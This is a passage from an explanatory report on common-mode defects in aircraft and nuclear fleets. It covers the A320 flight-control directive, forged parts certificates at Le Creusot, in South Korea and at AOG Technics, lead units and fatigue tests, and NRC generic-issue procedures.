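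On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. High-energy particles can change a value stored in a computer's memory, and good software detects such errors or limits their effect. EASA issued an emergency directive that evening, warning that the fault could move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, far enough to overstress the aircraft. Airlines had to fix each aircraft before its next passenger flight. They could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*.

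About 6,000 A320-family jets needed the fix. That was about 53 percent of the fleet by Airbus's count of around 11,300 aircraft in operation, or 63 percent by the count of just over 9,500 in an industry database used by AirlineGeeks. The order came on the weekend after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest of the year for American airlines.

The disruption was small because most airlines only had to load the previous version of the software. The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* reported that this would clear about two thirds of the aircraft fairly quickly. Kammel and Philip's sources said about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. If each of those had waited two weeks, they would have been grounded for a total of 14,000 aircraft-days, almost 30 times the total for software changes on the whole fleet. But Airbus said on 1 December that fewer than 100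 aircraft still needed a fix. American Airlines had about 340 to fix, at around two hours each, and expected to do nearly all of them in two days. British Airways, easyJet and Wizz Air reported only minor effects.

The order disrupted some airlines more. The Colombian airline Avianca, which relies heavily on the A320, said the order affected more than 70 percent of its fleet, and the airline stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December.

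Airbus could move quickly because an earlier version of the software had already flown safely on the same aircraft. Boeing had no such version for the MAX, because every MAX had flown with MCAS since entering service and removing it would have left an aircraft that did not meet the handling rules. Boeing had to write new software and have the FAA test it. If the old A320 software had also been vulnerable, 6,000 aircraft might have waited for a new version, losing 42,000 aircraft-days each week.

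The two cases also differ in how much harm occurred before the groundings. One A320 had dropped briefly and then landed safely, and American found no sign of similar events in its fleet. Airbus and EASA still took 29 days to trace the cause and order the fix, while thousands of aircraft with the vulnerable software kept flying. Regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash.

### Airlines with one type or one engine

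A defect that grounds a small share of the world's aircraft can ground a large share of one airline's fleet. The table gives approximate figures for the events above. Its last column covers each airline's main fleet, excluding regional partners.

| Airline | Cause and date | Aircraft parked | Share of its fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go First | Pratt engines, May 2023 | 25 | About half |
| Alaska | MAX 9, January 2024 | 65 | 28% |
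| Wizz Air | Pratt engines, early 2024 | About 45 | 22% |
| IndiGo | Pratt engines, early 2024 | About 75 | 20% |
| Spirit | Pratt engines, 2024 average | About 25 | 12% |
| United | MAX 9, January 2024 | 79 | 8% |
| Southwest | 737 MAX, March 2019 | 34 | 5% |
| American | 737 MAX, 2019 | 24 | 3% |

Alaska and United show the effect of concentration most clearly because the same fault grounded their MAX 9s on the same day. United had more MAX 9s than Alaska but lost a much smaller share of its fleet because it also flew several other types. Alaska had retired its last Airbus jets three months earlier to fly only 737s.

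Go First, an Indian budget airline, filed for insolvency in May 2023 and blamed Pratt's engines. Pratt denied responsibility and said the airline had long failed to pay its bills. Go First filed more than two months before the powder contamination became public, and its parked aircraft had other engine problems, mainly parts wearing out sooner than expected and a shortage of spares. The case is therefore evidence that relying on one engine maker is dangerous, but not evidence of harm from the contamination.

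Spirit, an American budget airline that flew only the A320 family, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024. It too had other problems. It had lost money every year since 2020, and in January 2024 a judge had blocked its sale to JetBlue. Pratt agreed to compensate it for the parked aircraft. The engine defects made its position worse, but it is unclear whether it would have avoided bankruptcy without them.

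IndiGo and Wizz Air each parked a fifth or more of their aircraft and stayed in business. IndiGo, India's largest airline, kept older aircraft for longer and leased others. After earlier trouble with Pratt, it had also chosen CFM engines for its newer A320neos from 2019, so the defect did not affect those aircraft. An airline can therefore keep a single aircraft type and a single pool of pilots while buying engines from two makers. By the square-root rule for reserves, splitting the engines evenly would require about 41 percent more spares. This is probably cheaper than adding a second aircraft type, which would also divide the pilots.

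Airlines with one type also avoid many groundings. Southwest flies only Boeing aircraft, so neither the Pratt engine inspections nor the A320 order affected it. American was affected by both the MAX grounding and the A320 order, which covered roughly a third of its fleet. A mixed fleet has more frequent but smaller stoppages. If each could be fixed in two hours, an airline would have little reason to pay for a second type as protection.

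Commonality also helped Southwest during the MAX grounding. Its MAX pilots could immediately return to flying older 737s, whereas pilots rated only for a grounded type have nothing to fly until they retrain. The grounding still cost Southwest money, because Boeing stopped delivering aircraft that the airline had included in its schedules, but Southwest stayed profitable in 2019.

Southwest was also lucky that it had received only 34 MAX aircraft when the grounding began. At the end of 2025 it had 300, and the same grounding would have parked 37 percent of its fleet. That share will keep growing as Southwest retires its older 737s, so a grounding would leave more pilots with no other aircraft to fly.

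## Falsified records and faulty parts from shared suppliers

IndiGo bought engines from a second maker, so Pratt & Whitney's engine problems affected only part of its fleet. Buying from two makers protects a buyer less when both use the same supplier, such as a forge or a metal trader.

Buyers cannot tell from the outside how a forge heated a block of steel, or whether a cable would keep working in an accident, so they rely on certificates from the manufacturer or a laboratory. If a certificate is false, the part may still be sound, but the buyer no longer has evidence that it is. Operators have therefore stopped machines that were running normally to check their parts.

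### The forge at Le Creusot

Creusot Forge, in eastern France, made large steel parts for reactors. It belonged to Areva, the French reactor builder, whose reactor business EDF later took over and renamed Framatome. In December 2005 ASN wrote to EDF about manufacturing irregularities at the forge and urged it to monitor the work closely. ASN sent several more warnings over the following years, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but the forge still made the lid and bottom of the reactor vessel for Flamanville 3.

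At the end of 2014, the steel of both pieces was found to contain too much carbon. ASN asked Areva to review the quality of the forge's past work, and the reviewers found a different problem in its files. In spring 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of them still in use in France (Power Magazine, *Records Analysis Complete at Le Creusot Forge, Nuclear Parts Production Ramped Up*). ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva’s Creusot Forge plant* (2016) describes inconsistencies, changes and omissions in the production files. The forge had not always sent its customer or ASN the details of heat treatment, mechanical tests or chemical analyses.

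The count for EDF's working reactors rose from 33 in April 2016 to 80 in June and 87 by October. The 80 that ASN listed in June were in 21 reactors, of which 12 were CPY, five CP0, two P'4, one P4 and one N4. Every series had at least one affected reactor, so changing designs had not contained the problem in France. Buying from several forges might have contained it, but only a few in the world can make parts of this size.

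EDF concluded that 79 of the 80 irregularities had no consequences for safety. The other concerned a steam generator at Fessenheim 2, and EDF shut the reactor on 13 June 2016. In 2008 the forge had made the steam generator's lower shell by a process that did not match the technical file Areva submitted. ASN, unaware of this, certified the steam generator in 2012 based on a review, several inspections and a high-pressure water test. It later said it would have refused if it had known.

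These checks were poorly suited to finding the fault. The reviewers were reading an inaccurate file, and a pressure test shows that a shell holds pressure on the day of the test, not how well its steel will resist cracking years later. The forge's internal production record did show the departure from the standards, so Areva could find it once someone compared that record with the file. ASN suspended the certificate in July 2016, and EDF did not restart the reactor until 2018.

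ASN gave priority to the 23 cases that looked most serious. It accepted 21 of them as harmless, leaving Fessenheim 2 and a steam generator at Bugey 4, but called the practices unacceptable whatever their effect on safety (ASN, *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*). It then had EDF extend the review to every file for parts forged there. By September 2017 the original count stood at 89, and EDF had also reported 601 deviations in the files of just twelve reactors, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). The two figures aren't comparable, because the wider review also counted departures from the forge's internal rules. ASN made each reactor's restart after refueling depend on the results.

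Framatome finished analyzing the files in July 2018. It had reviewed 1,925 records and reported no part unfit for service. Framatome had an interest in that conclusion, but by then ASN had examined some of the reviews and agreed to let 31 reactors operate. Most of the damage therefore came from having to establish that the parts were sound. Areva also informed the foreign customers whose parts had irregular files.

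### Excess carbon in steam generators

The excess carbon was a defect in the metal and would have been there even if no records had been falsified. When a very large block of steel solidifies, carbon can collect in some zones and make the steel there more brittle. After the discovery at Flamanville, EDF looked for the same weakness in reactors already running. It found high carbon in some channel heads, which are the domed lower ends of steam generators and hold the reactor's own cooling water.

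Creusot Forge and Japan Casting & Forging Corporation (JCFC) had made these heads, which were in 18 reactors. The problem was serious in 12 of them, all with JCFC parts, according to Power Magazine's *France's Nuclear Storm*. The specification allowed 0.22 percent carbon. EDF first estimated that the heads contained at most 0.3 percent, but early measurements at Tricastin 1 and 3 found 0.39 percent. IRSN, ASN's technical adviser, had accepted continued operation under extra precautions, but in October 2016 it recommended stopping all but one of the reactors with JCFC parts.

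Seven of the 12 were already shut down for planned work, and ASN ordered EDF to shut down the other five for tests by 18 January 2017. Eight of the 12 belonged to the CPY series, two to CP0 and two to N4. The N4 reactors at Civaux were among the 12 but those at Chooz were not, so the origin of the parts mattered more than the design of the reactor. None of the 1,300 MWe reactors was affected.

EDF had bought from two forges on different continents, but carbon can collect in any very large block of steel, and both forges had the problem. Buying from two suppliers would have given more protection if the second had used a different process.

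By late October 2016, France had 20 of its 58 reactors offline, including several stopped for other reasons, such as Paluel 2, where a steam generator had fallen during its removal. EDF cut its forecast of nuclear output for the year from 395–400 TWh to 380–390 TWh. The midpoint fell by 12.5 TWh, less than a sixth of the drop in output in 2022. Each affected reactor needed weeks of tests, whereas many of the reactors with stress corrosion needed new pipes.

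EDF maintained that the safety margins were very large, even in an accident. ASN replied, in effect, that it could not rely on margins it had not yet verified. ASN eventually accepted the Flamanville vessel on condition that EDF later replace the lid. Areva had used a similar forging technique for five other EPRs in China, England and the United States, some of which were only planned, so the discovery also mattered to buyers outside the French fleet.

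### South Korea's forged test certificates

State-owned Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) runs all of South Korea's reactors. In November 2012 the government announced that suppliers had sold KHNP parts with false quality certificates. An industry summary quoted by WISE International (2017), an antinuclear group, lists eight suppliers, about 60 forged certificates and 7,682 components delivered between 2003 and 2012. The components were worth about 820 million won in all, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*, or roughly $100 each.

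The government described the parts as non-critical, and they were worth less than a million dollars. KHNP still took two large reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6, offline to replace the parts, because nobody could vouch for them. Three other reactors stayed in operation during the work.

The next discovery was more dangerous. After a tip-off in April 2013, investigators found that an employee of a Korean testing institute had forged results for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment in an accident, and attributed them to an overseas laboratory. The cables had failed nine of 12 tests relevant to a loss-of-coolant accident, according to Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013). Reactors had used them since December 2011. A cable can work for years in normal conditions and still fail in hot steam, so routine inspection in a running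 plant would not have revealed the weakness that the laboratory tests were meant to catch.

In May the nuclear regulator halted two reactors and kept two more from starting, which left 10 of the country's 23 reactors offline as summer approached. It would not let the four run until KHNP had replaced the cables, about 5 kilometers in each reactor. The regulator expected the work to take about four months, but it was still unfinished in October. The government warned of shortages and considered rolling blackouts.

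Officials then checked the records of the whole program. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reported 277 forged documents among 22,000 (1.3 percent) for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 (0.9 percent) for eight others, five of them under construction. Prosecutors had indicted 100 people by October 2013, including a former chief executive of KHNP. Officials also said that faulty parts had caused 128 abrupt shutdowns in ten years. AFP's *S. Korea finds forged reactor safety documents* (2013) noted that they did not specify whether those parts had forged certificates, so this evidence does not show that the forgeries caused any of the shutdowns.

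A more varied set of reactor designs would have done little to help, because whether a reactor had the cables depended more on when they were bought than on its design. Shin Kori 3 and 4, which were then being built to a larger and newer design, had the same cables, while older reactors similar to the four that stopped did not. Having many suppliers did not help in the 2012 case either, because eight of them had submitted forgeries and one company's purchasing staff had accepted them all. Separate utilities that checked their suppliers independently might have caught some of the forgeries sooner.

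### Engine parts with forged certificates

In aviation an approved inspector signs a release certificate declaring that a part is airworthy, and a mechanic may not fit the part without it. AOG Technics, a small British parts broker, forged these certificates. Its director, Jose Zamora, ran the business from his home in Surrey. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Picken* (Picken, 2026), he sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers from January 2019 to July 2023 for about £6.9 million, an average of about £115 each. Most were bolts, seals, washers and other small items for the CFM56, CFM International's older engine.

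An employee of the Portuguese airline TAP emailed Zamora copies of about 140 genuine certificates, and he started by altering the details. In 2020 a graphic designer helped him make his own certificates. He also invented staff, including a quality director, to make the company look larger.

TAP's maintenance division began buying from AOG in 2022 and fitted AOG's parts to 52 engines, some belonging to other airlines. In June 2023, while discussing the correct configuration of a turbine damper with CFM, TAP mentioned that it had also received the part from AOG. TAP sent details of the part's certificate to Safran, one of CFM's two owners, which replied that the person named as its signatory did not work there. When TAP contacted AOG, AOG replied in the name of the invented quality director and asked for the parts back for an internal investigation. TAP quarantined them instead.

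The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* credits the discovery to an airline that asked Safran whether a part was authentic, but Picken's fuller account suggests that the fraud came out by chance, in a conversation about something else. Any customer could have exposed it earlier by asking the manufacturer to confirm a certificate, since the issuer has to keep a copy for that purpose. In August 2023 EASA asked owners to do this for every part from AOG. Until then buyers had trusted the documents, which the rules entitled them to do and which Picken called almost indistinguishable from genuine ones.

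American Airlines never dealt with AOG but found AOG's parts, bought through other suppliers, in 28 engines. An airline that had split its fleet between Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s could have had them in both, because the CFM56 powers versions of each. A few of the parts even had forged Pratt & Whitney certificates. But airlines had to take out of service only the engines in which they found suspect parts, so far fewer aircraft were grounded than after a fault in the engine's design.

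Investigators put the losses at £39.3 million, using figures from customers and others in the supply chain who accounted for £4.38 million of AOG's sales. Those buyers lost about £9 for every £1 they had spent. The defense warned that the total might count some losses twice, for example by including both the cost of leasing a replacement and the profit lost on the parked aircraft, while other victims had given no figures. American alone reported $29.2 million, more than half of it for leasing 23 spare engines.

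Zamora said he had believed the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety problem with any of them. Picken answered that without genuine documents nobody could know. Zamora had pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading, and in February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and barred him from running a company for eight years. Proceedings to recover the money continue, according to the Serious Fraud Office's case page, *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024, since updated).

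### Titanium with false papers

In June 2024 the FAA and EASA were investigating titanium that had reached both Boeing and Airbus with apparently false records. Boeing had alerted the FAA, and Italy's aviation authority had alerted EASA, according to Argus' *FAA, EASA probe Boeing, Airbus Ti parts* (2024). The metal came from a Chinese supplier starting around 2019 and passed through several companies that made components for Spirit AeroSystems. Spirit builds fuselages for Boeing and wings for Airbus, so a fleet split between the two manufacturers could still have contained the suspect metal.

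Staff at companies that handled the titanium reported the problem. An Italian firm, Titanium International Group, noticed that it looked different from earlier deliveries and then concluded that the metal's papers were probably not genuine. ABC News' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing* also mentions a parts supplier that found small holes from corrosion. Spirit, Boeing and Airbus say that extensive tests confirmed the metal's strength and composition. If they are right, testing the strength of each batch would not have exposed the fraud. The corrosion is a reason to treat their claim with some caution.

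In a separate case, prosecutors in Brindisi, in southern Italy, allege that two subcontractors of the Italian aerospace group Leonardo used pure titanium where the design called for a titanium alloy, which made the parts much weaker. ANSA's *Brindisi probe on unsafe Boeing 787 Dreamliner components* (2024) says the parts went into two sections of the 787. The prosecutors' experts counted at least 4,829 titanium and 1,158 aluminum parts that did not comply, according to AlCircle's *Non-compliant aluminium & titanium parts for Boeing spark criminal charges*.

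Boeing had reported badly made parts in 2021, and investigators concluded that the practice had gone on for at least five years. *Hoe Italiaanse bedrijven Boeing onderdelen vervalsten* (Up in the Sky, 2025) reported that the court had postponed the hearing from March to 15 May 2025. No verdict has become public since. Boeing and Leonardo both say that the authorities regard them as victims. According to the allegations, the weak parts were all for the 787, so an airline with several aircraft types would have had fewer aircraft at risk.

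### French checks on suppliers after Creusot

No scheduled inspection of finished parts revealed the false papers in these cases, so tips from people in the industry matter. In November 2018, ASN set up a website for reporting irregularities. By the following May it had received 22 warnings (Insurance Journal, 2019) and had begun investigating a few that looked like fraud.

ASN's successor, ASNR, has continued to look for what it calls counterfeits, falsifications and suspected fraud, under an action plan that dates from 2018. On 26 January, it inspected how an operator prevents and detects them (ASNR, 2026). In December 2025, it examined how EDF's antifraud team follows up weak signals, the small oddities that EDF's staff notice when they visit suppliers' factories. Following up such oddities fits the evidence better than checking more certificates by eye, since the Italian titanium buyer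 caught the false papers by noticing that something looked odd.

In its report for 2025, ASNR said that suppliers' manufacturing quality had visibly improved and that inspectors saw a better safety culture. But it again found that some companies in EDF's subcontracting chain had not properly absorbed the standards for nuclear work, largely because nobody had clearly explained why the requirements mattered. ASNR also said that EDF gave this too little weight when it approved suppliers. These findings concern competence rather than dishonesty, but a supplier that does not understand why a test matters may find it easier to skip it or make up the result.

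For the EPR2, Framatome and EDF carried out many trials in 2025 to show that they could control the forging processes. ASNR has also pressed for standard technical requirements that cover subcontractors, according to Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire*. A supplier with one clear set of rules should make fewer mistakes, and inspectors can compare its work across reactors. But a supplier that makes a faulty part, or falsifies its records, could do so for all six reactors on order.

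## Lead units that show a defect before the rest of the fleet

Inspectors check certificates and test new parts to find faults that already exist, but other faults develop with use, as metal cracks, wears or turns brittle. Operators can sometimes catch these early by watching a lead unit, one that is older or more heavily used than the others. Airlines call it the fleet leader. If it cracks, they can inspect or strengthen the other aircraft before those reach the same age.

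Some units are ahead only because they entered service first. Engineers can also create a lead by aging a sample or a test airframe faster than anything in service.

### Reactors, fuel, engines and helicopters that go first

The first reactor of a new design is a natural lead unit. Flamanville 3, in France, was so late that builders in China and Finland finished reactors of the same design, the EPR, first. At Taishan 1, in China, some parts of the fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) wore down during the second period between refuelings. EDF had seen similar wear in several French reactors and proposed using about sixty reinforced assemblies at Flamanville. Valve corrosion at Olkiluoto, in Finland, led EDF to check the valves at Flamanville, where it found traces of corrosion and changed the material of some parts.

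Fuel makers test a new fuel by putting a few lead test assemblies into an ordinary reactor. The US Department of Energy wanted to use up surplus weapons plutonium by mixing it into civilian fuel, and in spring 2005 Duke Energy loaded four assemblies of this mixed-oxide fuel into Catawba 1, in South Carolina. According to AREVA's *Poolside Postirradiation Examination of MOX Lead Assemblies* (2009), engineers examined the assemblies in fall 2006, found them within limits and returned them to the reactor. By spring 2008 they had grown longer than the limit for a third period of use, so Duke did not put them back.

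Friends of the Earth called the excess growth a safety hazard in *Nuclear fuel test failure raises concerns* (2008) and said that Duke had aborted a test planned to last four and a half years. In World Nuclear News' *Areva*, a company spokesman called the growth "extremely slight" and said the growth limit was separate from the safety limits. AREVA's report describes the third period as optional and says the first two were enough to qualify the fuel. Even on the company's account, the test ended without data on how this fuel behaves after longer use. But the excess growth appeared in four assemblies before any reactor depended on the fuel.

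Engine makers learn a lot from the first engines to come in for overhaul. Rolls-Royce (2020) announced in August that it had found wear in compressor blades of its Trent XWB-84, which powers the Airbus A350. The affected engines had flown for four to five years without trouble in flight. Just over 100 engines were that old, and Rolls-Royce had inspected most of them and found wear in a minority, usually on one or two blades. Aviation Week's *Rolls-Royce Acts On Trent XWB High-Time Wear Issue* reported cracks in the roots of the blades. The search added little work because mechanics were already taking the engines apart on schedule. They strip 1,400 of the engine's 18,000 parts at this overhaul, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent XWB in focus*.

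The US Army has created lead units by flying a few helicopters more often and harder than the rest. Gorak and Kwinn (2004), in *Lead-the-Fleet*, report that the program's first run, from 1986 to 1995, produced 11 modification orders, 13 proposed engineering changes and 11 changes to maintenance, and saved about $100 million. The program sponsored their study, so the savings figure deserves some caution. The Army ended the first run for lack of money and resumed flights under a new program in May 2002. Flying helicopters harder also makes them less typical of the fleet, and Gorak and Kwinn found that data from the new program did not correlate with data from the rest of the fleet.

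### Steel samples inside the reactor vessel

The steel vessel around a reactor's fuel has no backup, and neutrons from the fuel slowly make it brittle. The NRC describes in the Federal Register (2020) how operators monitor this. Before the reactor starts, engineers seal small notched bars of the vessel's own steel and weld metal in capsules and place them between the fuel and the vessel wall. Because the bars are closer to the fuel, they absorb neutrons faster than the wall does and become brittle first. Instruments in each capsule record the neutron dose and the highest temperature.

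Every few years the operator removes a capsule of steel bars during a shutdown. Laboratory staff break the bars at a range of temperatures and measure how much energy each absorbs. Brittle steel absorbs little, and steel becomes more brittle as it gets colder. The staff find the temperature at which a bar absorbs 41 joules, subtract the corresponding temperature for bars that were never in the reactor, and add the difference to the steel's original reference temperature. The higher the result, the warmer the vessel has to be to resist cracking. This matters most in an accident, when pumps may inject cold water into a hot vessel.

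At Genkai 1, a Japanese reactor that started in 1975, this procedure revealed much more embrittlement than the early samples had suggested. The figures come from *玄海原子力発電所１，２号機（廃止措置中）について* (2022), a note by the plant's operator, Kyushu Electric. The third column gives the years of full-power running needed for the vessel to receive the same dose a quarter of the way into its wall.

| Capsule removed | Neutron dose (10¹⁹ per cm²) | Equivalent full-power years | Reference temperature |
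|---|---|---|---|
| November 1976 | 0.5 | 5 | 35 °C |
| April 1980 | 2.1 | 20 | 37 °C |
| February 1993 | 3.5 | 33 | 56 °C |
| April 2009 | 6.5 | 66 | 98 °C |

A straight line through the first two results would have predicted about 43 °C in 2009. But the jump from 56 to 98 °C was less sudden than it looks, because the last capsule had absorbed nearly twice the dose of the one before, and the temperature rose by about 14 °C per unit of dose in both of the last two intervals. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, ranked Genkai 1 as the worst of the country's reactors on this measure. It also reported that the utility redrew its prediction curve to pass through the new result, and that the redrawn curve put the vessel itself at about 80 °C after 35 years.

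Kyushu Electric says that 98 °C is not a temperature at which the vessel would crack. The last capsule had received the dose that the vessel's inner surface would reach about 58 years after the reactor started, so the samples were roughly 24 years ahead of the vessel. That gave the regulator time to study the result. After 14 meetings with outside experts, it concluded in August 2012 that the vessel was sound up to that dose. Kyushu Electric claims only that the reactor could run for 60 years in total, not for another 60 as UPI (2012) reported. The company closed the reactor in April 2015.

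Samples from one reactor can be a poor guide to another. The third capsule from Genkai 1 gave a reference temperature of 56 °C, while a capsule from neighboring Genkai 2 gave 13 °C despite a slightly higher dose. American rules let a group of reactors rely on samples from only some of them, provided the designs and operating conditions are similar. The reliability of this approach depends on how well engineers match the steels.

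According to CNIC, a team led by Professor Ino argues that embrittlement in boiling water reactors depends on how fast the neutrons arrive as well as on the total dose. If a slow dose does more damage than a fast one of the same size, samples close to the fuel would make the vessel look tougher than it is. A Japanese court earlier rejected Ino's evidence on this point, and the argument may not apply to pressurized water reactors like Genkai's.

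Reactors that run longer than planned can run short of test specimens. Japan's code has included methods for rebuilding them since 2007, according to *Surveillance Program for Irradiation Embrittlement of Reactor Pressure Vessels in Japan* (2018).

### Fatigue tests on complete airframes

Aircraft makers can simulate a whole lifetime of flying on the ground. Veitch and Laprade's *Recent Developments in the Joint Strike Fighter Durability Testing* describes how this is done for the F-35, an American fighter with a design life of 8,000 flight hours. Technicians mount a complete airframe in a rig, where jacks at about 150 points push and pull on it to reproduce the loads of maneuvers and buffeting. Sensors record the strain in critical places, and the technicians stop from time to time to look for cracks. They repair any they find and continue until the airframe has been through 16,000 simulated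 hours, or two lifetimes.

Fatigue tests go beyond one lifetime because the test airframe may be stronger than others of its design, or pilots may fly some aircraft harder than planned.

The F-35B test started in July 2010. By November, at about 1,500 hours, technicians had found a major crack in one of the bulkheads that hold the wings on. POGO's *What the Pentagon's Top Tester Said About the F-35B* quotes the Pentagon's testers as saying that a failure there in flight would endanger the aircraft. The testers also linked the choice of bulkhead material to earlier efforts to save weight. More cracks appeared at about 7,000 and 9,000 hours.

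Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, dealt with the first crack by adding steel straps to aircraft it had already built and thickening the bulkhead in later ones. The area that cracked at 9,000 hours had no room for thicker metal, so Lockheed used laser pulses to compress the metal's surface there, which makes it harder for a crack to start or grow. EDF's pipe clamps work on the same principle. The 111 F-35Bs built before the treatment reached the production line would have to go back to a depot for it.

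The program suspended the test in February 2017, after 16,000 simulated hours, because the airframe had so many repairs that it no longer represented production aircraft, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Pentagon report reveals the F-35 faults found by test engineers*. By then the plan was to simulate 24,000 hours for each variant. The War Zone's *USMC's Older F-35Bs May Only Be Able To Fly Around A Quarter* reported that only the F-35A's test airframe had reached that total, and that the earliest F-35Bs might last only about a quarter of their planned 8,000 hours.

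### How much warning a lead unit gives

The lead unit has to be far enough ahead for operators to act before the others develop the same defect. Suppose one aircraft has flown 4,000 more cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing) than any other, and the others each fly 3,000 cycles a year. Operators then have 4,000 ÷ 3,000 years, or about 16 months, before the next aircraft reaches the same count. If mechanics inspect the leader only once a year, a crack may be almost a year old when they find it, which leaves about four months. That would be too short for a repair like the one on Pratt & Whitney's contaminated engine disks, which took 250 to 300 days per engine.

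The lead aircraft may also not be the first to crack. Suppose aircraft of one type crack after 60,000 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 6,000 (invented figures). The difference between two aircraft then has a standard deviation of about 8,500 cycles, so an aircraft 4,000 cycles behind the leader has a 32 percent chance of cracking first. With dozens of aircraft at that distance, at least one will probably crack before the leader. A test airframe taken to twice the design life has a much larger lead, so ordinary variation matters less.

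A planned lead can shrink. *Surveillance Program Lessons Learned* (2018) includes samples that lag in exposure among the problems with reactor capsules.

The lead unit must also be ahead in whatever makes the defect grow. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and died. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes each. Cracks in a pressurized fuselage grow mainly with the number of flights, because each one inflates and deflates the cabin. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, Aloha did its heaviest inspection every 15,000 flight hours, while Boeing recommended every 20,000. But Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed, so its inspection interval, measured in flights, was about 50 percent longer than Boeing's.

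Aloha's high-cycle 737s were lead units for the type. Operators had reported corrosion in the joints between fuselage panels since 1970, and by 1987 they had found cracks at several of these joints. Boeing's bulletin covered the joint that later failed, but the FAA ordered inspections of only two others. Boeing discussed the deteriorated condition of Aloha's high-cycle aircraft with the airline but not with the FAA. A passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded the accident flight and did not mention it to the crew. Even a large lead helps only if people inspect the right places and pass on what they find.

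After the accident, investigators recommended that every new type of jet airliner go through a full-scale fatigue test to at least twice its expected service life.

When no unit is clearly ahead, an operator can inspect a random sample. Suppose inspectors check 20 units from a large fleet and find no defect. If a share p of the fleet had the defect, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

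p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If 20 inspected units are all clean, up to about 14 percent of the other units could still have the defect, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 clean units, and 1 percent would take 299. These figures assume that an inspection always finds the defect. If it finds the defect only half the time, the limit after 20 clean results rises to about 28 percent. Rolls-Royce said in 2020 that it had sampled "a number of" younger engines and found no unexpected wear, but that finding is hard to judge without knowing the number.

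### Defects that a lead unit does not reveal

In France, the 16 newest reactors were the most susceptible to stress corrosion, so the oldest units gave no warning. EDF would have needed a lead unit within the affected series. Four of the 16 were N4 reactors, which joined the grid within about three years of one another, so none of them could be far ahead of the others.

Software does not age. A new 737 MAX had the same fault in its flight-control software as one that had flown for two years. An unusual input triggers this kind of fault, so the fleet's total number of flights matters more than the age of any one aircraft. Suppose a fault appears once in a million flights and an airline tries the software on ten aircraft, each making four flights a day for three months. Over those flights, about 3,600 in total, the airline has roughly a 1 in 280 chance of seeing the fault. A fleet of 6,000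 aircraft flying at the same rate would make a million flights in six weeks.

Wrong assumptions don't develop with age either, and tests can appear to confirm them. Before the Aloha accident, engineers believed that if the fuselage skin of a 737 tore, reinforcing straps would stop the tear and a flap of skin would open, letting the air out safely. They considered such damage too obvious to need special inspections. The FAA says several tests and the fleet's history had seemed to support the engineers' belief. But on the Aloha aircraft, many small cracks had formed along the same row of rivets and joined up.

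A rapid build-up reduces the value of a lead unit even when the defect grows with use. The Pentagon trusted digital design tools and planned to take delivery of hundreds of F-35s during flight testing, according to FlightGlobal. By November 2012 the program had completed about 34 percent of its planned flight testing and was starting the fifth of 11 initial production lots, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The fatigue test gave engineers time to strengthen the bulkheads before they failed in flight, but it came too late to keep the weakness out of the aircraft already built.

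France built its reactors quickly too, and the oldest CPY reactor is at most about seven years older than the youngest. If a part that EDF cannot replace began to fail in the oldest, EDF would have at most about seven years before the youngest reached the same age, and building a single CPY reactor took about five and a half years.

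## How regulators turn one plant's fault into an order for all

An early warning from one unit helps the others only if it reaches the people who run them. EDF can pass a finding from one of its plants directly to the others. In the mixed American fleet, the NRC has to work out which other plants may have the fault and what it can require their owners to do.

### The generic issues program

In October 1976 the commissioners who head the NRC told their staff to plan how to resolve generic issues, which are safety questions that concern more than one plant. Congress made this a legal duty in December 1977, according to the NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the program. The NRC publicly catalogues the issues and their outcomes in NUREG-0933. Its *Summary Status of All Generic Safety Issues* lists 876 entries, including 369 from the action plan that followed the accident at Three Mile Island.

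Anyone, including members of the public, may propose an issue. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* describes five stages. The staff identified an issue, checked that the proposal was ready for review, screened it against the program's criteria, estimated the risk, and then assessed which rules or guidance would deal with it. In January 2015 the NRC reduced the stages to three: screening, assessment, and implementation by the office that regulates the plants.

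To pass the screening, an issue must affect at least two facilities, be well defined, have a risk that the staff can estimate, and fall outside the NRC's other programs. The NRC usually deals with urgent faults directly, so the program mostly handles slower problems that no other part of the agency has taken on.

### What the NRC can require of a plant

The NRC has several ways to tell plant owners about a fault found elsewhere.

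| Document | Purpose | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Passes on experience from other plants | Consider whether it applies; no reply needed |
| Regulatory issue summary | Explains the NRC's position | Usually nothing |
| Generic letter | Asks for action or information | Reply in writing |
| Bulletin | Asks for action or information urgently | Reply in writing, often within weeks |
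| Order | Imposes a requirement | Comply |

In *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*, Lochbaum (2013) sorts the first four by whether they raise awareness or ask for action. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the NRC, but he thought these documents made plants safer. He noted that very few of them dealt with human error.

A bulletin can ask for an inspection, but the owner only has to answer it. If the owner declines to inspect and explains why, the NRC must either accept the explanation or issue an order.

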